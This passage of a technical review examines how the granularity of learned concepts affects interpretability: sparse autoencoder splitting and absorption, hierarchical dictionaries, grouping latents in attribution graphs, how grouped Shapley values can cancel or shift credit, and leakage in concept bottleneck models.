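3. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f). The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that grows with the number of active latents or with the sum of their activations.

Suppose x is (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs x exactly with activations of 3 and 4. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), that latent alone can reconstruct x exactly with an activation of 5. The penalty is lower with the single latent, whether it is the number of active latents (1 instead of 2) or the sum of their activations (5 instead of 7).

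Two settings therefore control granularity. The dictionary size limits how many different concepts are available, and λ limits how many of them can be active at once. (Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the highest activations.) Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries of different sizes, all with the same λ, on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The table shows five of them. The last column shows the share of tokens on which an average latent is active, which is the number of active latents divided by the dictionary size.

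| Latents in dictionary | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Tokens that activate an average latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 1.4% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.09% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.04% |

Beyond 3,072 latents, enlarging the dictionary hardly changes how many latents are active on a token, so a reader would see a list of about the same length but with much more specific entries.

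### Splitting, composition and absorption

If latents were simply the model's own concepts, a larger dictionary would add missing concepts and leave the others alone. In practice the existing ones change too, in three ways that all reduce the number of active latents:

| Effect | Input | With general latents | With a specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | a comma | "punctuation" and "comma": 2 active | "comma": 1 active |
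| Composition | a blue square | "blue" and "square": 2 active | "blue square": 1 active |
| Absorption | the word "short" | "starts with S" and "short": 2 active | "short": 1 active |

Splitting replaces a general latent with several narrower ones. A small dictionary may have room only for a "punctuation" latent, which reconstructs commas and question marks roughly. A larger dictionary can have a separate latent for each, which reconstructs it exactly. Keeping the "punctuation" latent as well would activate a second latent on every comma without reducing the error, so the general concept disappears. Someone who wants to know whether the model distinguishes punctuation from words then has to find the narrower latents and group them.

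Composition merges independent concepts into a single latent. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, but every coloured shape then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one is active at a time. The penalty applies to active latents, not to dictionary size, so the nine-latent dictionary is penalised less. A dictionary limited to six latents cannot include all nine combinations. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 combined ones.

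In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. A "starts with S" latent is still useful for the many words that have no latent of their own. But if "short" has one, that latent can include the information that the word starts with S. The general latent then doesn't activate on "short", and a monitor that relied on it would miss the word. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. These gaps are harder to notice than splitting, because a reader who sees the label "starts with S" has no reason to expect exceptions.

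*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that splitting and absorption have the same cause. When the sparsity penalty adds up activations, no optimal dictionary can contain a latent that is active only when another is, as "labrador" would be with "dog". Splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the latents mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with separate breed latents, while absorption narrows "dog" to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own.

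Dorrell checked this on 3,700 latents from a GPT-2 dictionary. No pair broke the rule on the kind of text used in training, but some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, often because one latent was active only when another was. A dictionary without general concepts is therefore not evidence that the model lacks them, because the penalty would remove them anyway.

Enlarging a dictionary does not eventually produce a natural level of detail either. Dorrell shows that with unlimited latents, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own latent, as in the example of (3, 4). Because of the penalty, another latent brings no improvement once the remaining error for every data point is no larger than λ. The theory describes an ideal dictionary, and real encoders may fall short of it.

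### Do latents divide further?

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be what they call canonical units, a set that would be unique, complete (nothing missing) and atomic (no unit made of smaller ones).

The researchers tested completeness by stitching, which means inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent is "novel", because it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, it is a "reconstruction" latent, because the smaller dictionary already contained this information and it is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was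 below 0.7.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary (43 percent) were missing from the 768-latent one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

The researchers then went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps, doubling the size each time. At each step they first added the novel latents, which increased the number of active latents, and then swapped groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts, which reduced that number on average. Both changes generally lowered the error. A larger dictionary is therefore partly a finer version of a smaller one and partly an extension of it. This makes a small dictionary a risky way to get coarse concepts, because a dictionary of 768 latents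 leaves some subjects out, whereas a teacher who sorts 45 features into six groups still has all 45.

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To break latents down, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientist, Germany, famous person, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents for the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

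The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong options were random latents, and a single clue such as "sports" could rule them all out. The meta-latents also accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the latents' directions. "Scientist, Germany, famous person" would describe Max Planck about as well as Einstein, so the meta-latents probably miss some of what made the Einstein latent specific.

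Still, the meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 entries, which supports the idea that large dictionaries partly recombine the concepts of small ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the model's true units, and that researchers should try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. For example, an Einstein latent may be right for removing a model's knowledge of one person, while a scientist latent may be right for detecting a whole subject. Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing a size, and they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

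A latent can also look meaningful without being something the model uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. The fact that people can name the latents therefore does not by itself show that they are the model's own units.

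### Dictionaries that keep general concepts

Supporters of learned concepts can reply that these problems come from the training objective, which researchers can change. Matryoshka autoencoders, for example, train several nested dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct x on their own, as must a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at all these sizes.

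Suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent and the text contains commas and question marks. A "punctuation" latent gives a lower error than a "comma" latent, which would not help with question marks. Later latents can then add what distinguishes the two marks. Keeping the general concept means that a comma activates two latents instead of one.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) summarises earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B in which the Matryoshka design substantially reduced splitting, composition and absorption. The paper notes that the latents can still duplicate one another and may differ between training runs.

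To find a more stable set, they repeatedly trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 65,000 latents. After each run, they measured how much each latent in the innermost dictionary affected the model's next-token prediction, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of the total effect. They then fixed the encoder directions of these latents for the next run. After seven runs, 197 latents had passed the last two selections. Choosing latents by their effect on predictions fits the aim of finding units the model uses. But because later runs reused the fixed directions, the result shows only that these latents stayed useful, and independent runs might not find them again.

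*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. A latent below the top level can have a parent, and if it does, it can be active only when that parent is. This rules out the inconsistency in Uyterlinde and colleagues' image model, where "school" could be active without "building". When a latent stops activating during training, the algorithm moves it to a parent with more error left to explain.

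Two latents that are active together are not necessarily parent and child. In one case, a latent for times and weekdays seemed to have a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", only because the parent was weakly active on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' directions to point towards the child concept. In GPT-2 dictionaries of about 24,000 latents, their design produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the Matryoshka design. It was about as good at avoiding splitting and absorption, and slightly worse at avoiding composition. However, many of its latents were never active, and some pairs still had unrelated meanings.

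### When the penalty favours the parent

The penalty can also favour general concepts. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study how "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single "fruit" direction. They call this absorption too, but the word usually means that a general latent fails to activate where a specific one does. "Merging" would be a clearer name here.

In their model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a perpendicular part of length α that is unique to the child. Suppose k children are active at once. Representing each with its own latent costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the parent costs λ but loses the unique parts, which adds an error of kα². The parent is cheaper when

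λ > α² k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, so that α² = 0.25, the costs are:

| Active children | Separate latents | Parent only | Parent is cheaper if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | λ + 0.25 | never |
| 2 | 2λ | λ + 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4λ | λ + 1.00 | 0.33 |

This helps reconcile merging with splitting. A punctuation mark can't be both a comma and a question mark, so only one specific latent is ever active, and it is always preferred to the general one. A passage about fruit salad may involve several fruits at once, and a high enough penalty then favours the general latent, "fruit". Raising the penalty λ can therefore make concepts coarser or finer, depending on whether the specific concepts occur together.

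The formula also suggests that the Matryoshka design can lose detail by keeping the general concept. If the parent is already in the innermost dictionary, adding a child's unique part increases the loss by λ and removes an error of α², so it is worth adding only if λ is below α². With two active children and λ = 0.3, an ordinary dictionary would represent both, for a loss of 0.6 compared with 0.8 for the parent alone. The Matryoshka dictionary would leave both out, because adding their unique parts to the parent would raise the loss from 0.8 to 0.9.

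Zhang and colleagues' formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 of their simulated settings. This mostly confirms the arithmetic, since the simulation compared the same two quantities as the formula. The autoencoders they trained switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16 children, the dictionaries kept the parent alongside the children's unique parts.

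The researchers also tested families of words in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The balance between parent and child directions varied across families in roughly the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. This pattern did not appear in randomly assembled families. The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the researchers had replaced their preregistered measure and used a different one at each layer, though they chose both measures before testing them on new families.

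### Grouping latents in attribution graphs

Researchers can also combine a dictionary's existing latents. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show how this can make a concept finer. They treat a concept as a set of examples and look for latents that are all active together on those examples and no others. If a model represented age along a line, latents for "over 12" and "under 20" would together pick out teenagers. But no such combination could pick out everyone except teenagers, because those people are at both ends of the line. This kind of autoencoder therefore sometimes cannot separate a specific concept from the rest of its parent concept, however large its dictionary.

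Researchers more often combine latents to make concepts coarser, particularly when they draw attribution graphs. These graphs show which latents were active for one prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs with a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder that reproduces the computations of the model's layers. Even after they remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of latents and tens of thousands of connections.

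The researchers therefore group latents by hand into "supernodes". In one example, a model had to complete the abbreviation of "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three latents responded to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three together. In a text about electronics, the same latents might belong in separate groups.

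Some grouping is unavoidable because the latents are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve. Latents also became less general as the dictionary grew, but a smaller dictionary would have captured less of the model's computation.

Grouping by hand can take one to two hours per graph, and it probably loses information. The supernode for the basketball player Michael Jordan also contained latents for "Michael" and for other celebrities, and one latent that responded more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. Different prompts can also activate different members of what looks like the same group, which makes it hard to check whether a mechanism is general.

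Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later work has made progress with several approaches. For example, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives short descriptions of the latents to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and asks it to group them. The researchers compared the results with 15 graphs grouped by people. They also gave a language model a group's description and asked it to find which one of ten latents belonged to the group, and then which five of ten texts activated a member of the group.

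| Grouping | Latents per group | Found the member, percent | Found the texts, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 4.9 | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential latents | 4.0 | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 26.4 | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random | – | 22.1 | 54.7 |

GPT-5 mini's groups were at least as easy to recognise as the human ones. But the largest groups scored highest, so these tests cannot detect when a group has become too coarse. Better evidence comes from 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method found a group for the intermediate step (Texas in this example) in 97 of them. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely.

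*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups units by what they do instead of by their descriptions. The paper uses neurons, but the method also applies to latents. It compares which words in the prompt activate two units and which answers the units make more or less likely, then combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. Units with opposite effects on the answers get a similarity of zero, which largely avoids groups in which strong effects cancel out. With 16 groups, only 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method.

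However, Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand. On a scale where 1 means clearly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, their method scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. The model's units did not fall into obvious groups in either case.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses fixed rules to group latents, which makes the grouping easier to check. It merges latents that share a role and a name, usually taken from the word that activates them most. Latents that peak on "Texas" form one group, and those that promote "Austin" form another. To test the groups, the researchers suppress the latents for one place and amplify those for another, then compare the effect with that of changing equally influential latents chosen regardless of name. A rule based on a single word could still merge latents that respond to that word for different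 reasons.

GPT-5 mini's groups have a similar weakness because they don't reflect where in the prompt and in which layer a latent is active, or how latents affect one another. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show structure researchers already knew about. Ameisen and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some latents compute the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which made only the last digit wrong. A single group labelled "addition" would hide the difference between these two kinds of latents.

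## Whether a grouped explanation still describes the model

Even when a group contains the right features, it can hide how a model works because one score replaces several facts about the group's members. This is easiest to see in models small enough to explain correctly by hand.

### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a model computes 5a − 5b, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. Feature a contributes +5 and feature b contributes −5, so a group containing both contributes 0.

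The group's score of zero correctly measures how much the prediction changed when both inputs rose together, but it does not show whether the model uses them. If only a had risen, the prediction would have been 5. A teacher who helped a student change one of the two habits could therefore shift the prediction a lot, even though the group's score suggests that neither matters. One remedy is to show the total size of the contributions (here 10) next to the net score.

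When features are correlated, their contributions are more likely to cancel. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) simulated two highly correlated features, x and z, and an outcome that was 1 whenever x was larger than z. The pair completely determined the outcome but was rated less important than either feature alone, because the two contributions nearly cancelled in most cases. Clustering by correlation would group these two features together.

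Parts of a language model can also cancel each other out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied attention heads, components that move information between words, in models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some heads ("writers") raise the model's support for the correct answer and others ("cancellers") lower it. In one model, switching off the writers lowered support for the correct answer by 0.25 on a logarithmic scale, and switching off the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Switching off both changed almost nothing, so a researcher who tested them all as one group might have concluded that they did nothing. In another model the effects were −0.99 and +0.21, so a combined test would have found a clear effect.

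### Credit that depends on the grouping

Grouping can change the credit even when nothing cancels. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. The feature added last gets all the credit, and each feature is last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging two of the features leaves two units, each of which is last in half of the orders. The merged pair therefore gets 1/2, although its members had 2/3 between them when they were separate.

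Neither number is a mistake, because they answer different questions:

| Question about the three-feature model | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much credit does one feature get if all three are separate? | 1/3 |
| How much do two features get in total if all three are separate? | 2/3 |
| How much does the pair get if it counts as one unit? | 1/2 |
| How much does one member get if the pair counts as one unit and then divides its credit? | 1/4 |
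| How much would the output fall without the pair? | 1 |

The 1/4 is an Owen value, which first divides credit between groups and then within each group. *Dimensions of Power* recommends it when features belong together but the reader still needs to know what each one contributed. For the model 5a − 5b, it would still give +5 and −5. The Owen value depends on sensible groups, and *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that common ways of dividing images into segments violate consistency properties that a hierarchy of groups should have.

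Merging can also increase a pair's credit. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of the three features are present, each feature again gets 1/3 when treated separately. But a merged pair is enough by itself to make the output 1, so it gets 1 and the third feature gets 0, even though the model hasn't changed.

*Dimensions of Power* therefore warns against comparing scores from different groupings. This limits the usefulness of Jullum and colleagues' suggestion to explain one prediction under several groupings. A teacher can learn something from each explanation, but shouldn't conclude that a group matters less because its score is lower in one than in another.

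Jullum and colleagues proved that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. The three-feature models above break the first condition. Click data would probably break both, since students who watch more videos also tend to do more problems.

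Researchers disagree about which total to use when these conditions fail. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, because it is not a proper Shapley value for the groups and takes longer to compute. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) defend the sum in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, but for a different problem, paying the owners of training data. If the three features were datasets, someone who owned two of them would earn 1/2 as one company but 2/3 as two companies. Lee and colleagues call this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". They proved that adding up the members' individual values is the only rule that meets five fairness conditions, one of which is that a group's value must not depend on how the other data is grouped.

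The last condition is still attractive for explanations, even though they involve no payments. If the groups only organise a display, a teacher would not expect the score for "Assessment" to change because someone split "Effort" in two. The sum of the individual features' Shapley values suits this use. The group's own Shapley value is better when the features are present or absent together, for example because they all come from one sensor.

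A group's score also depends on which other inputs are missing. *FORTE* (2026) describes a system that decides which feature groups a commercial recommender can drop. The study started with 189 groups that had each looked unnecessary when shuffled alone, then tested them together in a fixed order. Of the 176 that had any effect, 68 (38.6 percent) mattered to the model. The order also affected the results, and fewer than a third of the groups looked unnecessary in every order.

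### Hiding a feature by regrouping its values

The values of a single feature can also be coarse or fine. Age, for example, can be recorded in years or in bands. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how this choice affects SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. They used survey data from Virginia to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

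For one person, age was the most important feature. Replacing exact ages with 12 equally wide bands moved it to fifth place, although the model stayed the same. This happened because Shapley values depend on how a case compares with the rest of the data. An age of 30 may be unusual among loan applicants, but "under 50" is typical, so age seems to explain less.

In some experiments the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places. Hwang and colleagues had retrained the model on the banded ages in these cases, so the new model may really have relied less on age. The better evidence comes from experiments in which they describe the model as fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. (Their formal definition of the method contradicts this by saying that the model always trains on the changed data.)

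These experiments imitated a company that wants to hide its use of age from an auditor. An algorithm searched for the band limits that ranked age as low as possible. It usually hid age better than equally wide bands did, and the explanations still matched the model's decision for at least 88 percent of people. Race was even easier to hide. In a second task, which predicted who had public health insurance, putting Black and White people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the explanations matched the decision in 98 percent of cases.

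These match rates offer little protection, because they measure only whether the contributions add up to the right decision. Moving credit from age to education leaves the sum unchanged. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also examine how the company prepared its data. For example, an auditor could ask for the same explanation with exact ages.

Splitting a feature can distort an explanation too. If "smoker" becomes two columns, one for yes and one for no, a non-smoker can receive credit twice for the same fact.

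### Single features can also mislead

Keeping every feature separate doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines near-duplicate features, such as total clicks and weekday clicks, whose order of importance can change when someone retrains the model. A complete ranking of them is therefore either unstable or makes a distinction the data doesn't support. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over several models and letting interchangeable features tie. A tie is similar to a group, since the reader learns only that the two features matter equally.

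Even a single feature's effects can cancel out. In an example from *Dimensions of Power*, the output is 1 if only the first of three features is present, or if only the other two are, and 0 otherwise. Adding the first feature raises the output by 1 when neither of the others is present and lowers it by 1 when both are. All three features have a Shapley value of 0, although the model responds to each of them.

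### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model is supposed to predict only from its named concepts. Hill and colleagues' digit experiment showed how information can leak through a coarse concept when the model represents it with a long vector. Leakage can also occur when every concept is a single number, if there are enough concepts.

Many recent bottleneck models use CLIP, which represents images and phrases as lists of numbers in a shared space. The model scores each concept by comparing the image's list with the phrase's. Suppose the image's list is (3, 4) and two arbitrary phrases have the lists (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their scores are 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7 and 3 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −1. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half the difference is 4, so the next layer can recover the image's whole list, whatever the phrases mean. In general, the scores for d phrases are enough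 to recover a list of d numbers, as long as no phrase's list is a weighted sum of the others.

The random-concept test checks how much a model's accuracy depends on its named concepts. Researchers replace those concepts with random phrases from a dictionary and train the model again. If accuracy hardly falls, the original names contributed little to it.

Wang and Paschke applied this test to their tree-shaped Concept Flow Models. They proved that a flat bottleneck can keep the classes separable with on the order of d random concepts. A tree with m decision nodes needs on the order of m·d, because each node solves a different problem and needs its own d concepts. For CLIP's 512 numbers (d = 512) and a tree with four decision nodes (m = 4), this comes to about 512 concepts for the flat model and 2,048 for the tree, ignoring constant factors.

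In practice, leakage began much earlier. With ten kinds of object, the flat model needed only 64 random phrases to reach 90 percent accuracy, compared with almost 95 percent for a model that used CLIP's numbers directly, probably because telling ten classes apart does not require all 512 numbers. The tree reached only 75 percent with the same phrases, but with four times as many, its accuracy closely followed the flat model's. A hierarchy therefore raises the number of concepts at which leakage becomes serious, but does not prevent it.

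The table compares random phrases with named concepts. All figures are percent accuracy, and the flat model with named concepts is an earlier method called LaBo.

| Images | Flat, random | Flat, named | Tree, random | Tree, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 89.20 | 90.93 | 76.46 | 91.59 |
| 100 kinds of object | 68.50 | 70.98 | 62.00 | 72.29 |
| Human actions | 79.15 | 84.62 | 72.76 | 84.60 |
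| Bird species | 52.23 | 65.13 | 47.08 | 65.68 |
| 200 kinds of object | 68.78 | 69.86 | 64.89 | 70.79 |

For 200 kinds of object, the flat model was only about one point more accurate with meaningful names than with random phrases. The gap was larger for the tree, mainly because the tree did worse than the flat model with random phrases. Some of this difference may come from the tree using fewer concepts, since a penalty that made the flat model use fewer random phrases generally lowered its accuracy too.

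The tree keeps some absurd concepts out of its explanations. For a picture of a cat, the flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree keeps in its vehicle branch. But the tree still listed "orange streaks" for a kingfisher that had none, so limiting which concepts a prediction can use does not ensure that the image contains them.

### Measuring accuracy against the number of concepts

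Since a model can gain accuracy just by adding concepts, researchers have proposed scores that consider both accuracy and the number of concepts. The simplest, the number of effective concepts, is the average number used to predict each class. Wang and Paschke report it alongside the relative gain in accuracy from replacing random phrases with named concepts. With ten kinds of object, this gain was 19.8 percent for the tree and 1.9 percent for LaBo.

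Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine accuracy and the number of concepts in a single score:

concept-efficient accuracy = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the classes. For ten classes, k is 4, since three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations. The setting β controls the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. With ten classes and that setting, a model that is 90 percent accurate scores 0.90 with 4 concepts, 0.76 with 16 and 0.68 with 64. A model with 64 concepts would have to be 99.6 percent accurate to match the score of the one with 16.

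Their own model merges concepts that respond to almost exactly the same images. In their main comparison, it had the highest accuracy and the highest combined score among nine bottleneck models on all eleven datasets. It also used, on average, 7,647 fewer concepts than one competitor, so merging near-duplicates need not reduce accuracy.

The two measures can disagree because concept-efficient accuracy counts the concepts in the whole model. It would treat a tree with 60 concepts the same as a flat model with 60, but the number of effective concepts would be much lower for the tree. The number of effective concepts seems more relevant to someone who reads one explanation at a time, and concept-efficient accuracy to someone who has to check the whole vocabulary.

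Neither score checks whether the concepts are correct. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add precision, the share of a model's active concepts that are in the image. They found that models often sacrifice precision for high accuracy. Ordinary concept accuracy can hide this. If 10 of 300 concepts are present, a model that marks all 300 absent is still correct on 290, or 97 percent.

In a human study, their combined measure matched people's trust more closely than standard measures did, but it requires images with correct concept labels. Trust also differs from faithfulness, because a model can correctly detect a bird's hooked beak and still use the beak's score to pass on other information.

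### How much a short explanation leaves out

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure how well a list of concepts reproduces an image classifier's output. They multiply each concept's activation by its stated importance, add up the results for each class, and compare the resulting probabilities with the model's. The error is 0 if all the probabilities agree and 1 if the explanation and the model assign probability to entirely different classes. They keep the calculation simple because it represents what a reader would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

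The measure was first tested on explanations of known quality. The model's own final layer served as a perfect explanation and had an error of 0. Random importance scores raised the error to 0.862, and making the concepts random too raised it to 0.883. Two older measures failed this test. One does not use importance scores, so its rating stayed perfect when they were random. In one version of the other, the perfect explanation agreed with the model's top class 9 percent of the time, while the explanation with random concepts and scores agreed 98 percent of the time.

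Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods with five concepts per class on photographs of objects:

| Method | Same top class as the model, percent | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2 | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7 | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4 | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6 | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3 | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2 | 0.932 |

CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method for splitting concepts into sub-concepts, usually pointed to the right class, but its error was almost as high as that of random concepts. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because CRAFT finds its concepts in images of one class and the test also applies them to images of other classes. CRAFT may still describe what the model uses to recognize a police van. The high error is a more serious problem for a user who wants to know why the model classified an image as a police van rather than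 an ambulance.

Even the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by an average of 3.67 years when the task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph.

Using more concepts did not reliably reduce error. As the number grew, CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one measure of error. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and they soon levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where improvement levels off. Earlier researchers had picked numbers such as 10 or 25 without much justification.

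Unlike most of the other methods, MCD and HU-MCD let one concept cover several directions inside the model. This makes each concept coarser, which helps five concepts account for more of the output but leaves a reader more to interpret within each one.

Kumar and Ahuja also reject tests that delete the most important concepts and measure how the prediction changes, because a model may behave unpredictably on an input with pieces missing. This criticism also applies to Boyle and colleagues' tool for dividing texts, whose faithfulness score depends on deleting words. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, however, works only on a model's final layer.

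### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the answer

An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the model recognised the toilet first. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether this is plausible. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the concepts in two common image collections, and compared how well these performed with how well models recognise the classes the concepts are supposed to explain.

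The measure was normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it. The normalisation makes rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scenes they explain. The gap was wider for birds, at 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than the bathroom.

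These results make it doubtful that the models reach their answers through the listed concepts, but they don't rule it out, because the comparison favours the classes. The scene model was trained to recognise scenes, while only a linear classifier on top of an existing network was trained to recognise the concepts. The finding is still a reason not to make concepts ever finer, since the model may be unable to reliably detect a detail such as the shape of a beak.

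An explanation also depends on the images used to define its concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units of one network with two different image collections, and 60 of them received very different labels. One unit was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second.

### Which failures belong to which grain

When groups are coarse, their members can cancel each other out, and merging racial categories can hide race. In both cases the missing information exists at a finer level, so an auditor can find it by examining the group's members separately or asking for the original values.

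Some problems with fine concepts remain even when a reader can expand a group to see the concepts inside it. Near-duplicate concepts have no stable order, small details may be too hard for the model to recognise, and a large set of concepts can pass on information unrelated to their names. Absorption, in which a general latent unexpectedly fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, also becomes possible once a dictionary has room for more specific latents. Checking for these problems requires a separate test, such as retraining the model or replacing its concepts with random ones.

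Other failures can occur at any granularity. Shapley values change when someone splits a group or merges two. Information can leak through a few coarse concepts if each is a long vector, or through many fine ones if each is a single number. Changing the size of the concepts also doesn't correct wrong importance scores, which may be why adding concepts helped so few of the methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested.

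## How many concepts a person can follow

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be too hard to read. How hard it is to read depends at least on how many concepts it contains, how much each one covers, and how well the reader already knows them. These factors are easy to confuse because they often change together. For example, sorting 45 features into six groups instead of twelve gives a teacher fewer concepts to read, but each group is larger on average and may need a name the teacher has never used, such as "Interaction Patterns".

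### Chunks and basic-level categories

Researchers who recommend short explanations often appeal to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Kumar and Ahuja, for example, give this as a reason to prefer a few concepts. In the best-known estimate, the psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) points out that an item can be a chunk, a group of smaller pieces that a person treats as one. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember one by one, but easy for someone who sees the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA in them.

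Chunking seems to favour coarse concepts, since one name can stand for many features and take up only one place in memory. However, the reader has to know the chunk already. The same letters in the order IACBIFASN also divide into three groups of three, but grouping them this way helps much less. The number seven doesn't transfer directly to explanations either, because the reader can usually look back at an explanation on the screen.

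In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people also have a preferred level of detail for everyday objects, which Rosch called the basic level. Most people who see a picture of a chair call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair, and they are quickest to confirm that this name matches the picture. Chairs have a lot in common and differ clearly from tables, whereas pieces of furniture have little in common and kitchen chairs differ little from other chairs.

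The basic level varies with expertise. In 1991, the psychologists James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested bird experts and dog experts on both kinds of animal. In their own field, the experts readily used the names of species or breeds, and identified animals at that level about as fast as they identified them as birds or dogs. In the other field, they preferred the basic-level names "bird" and "dog", as most people do.

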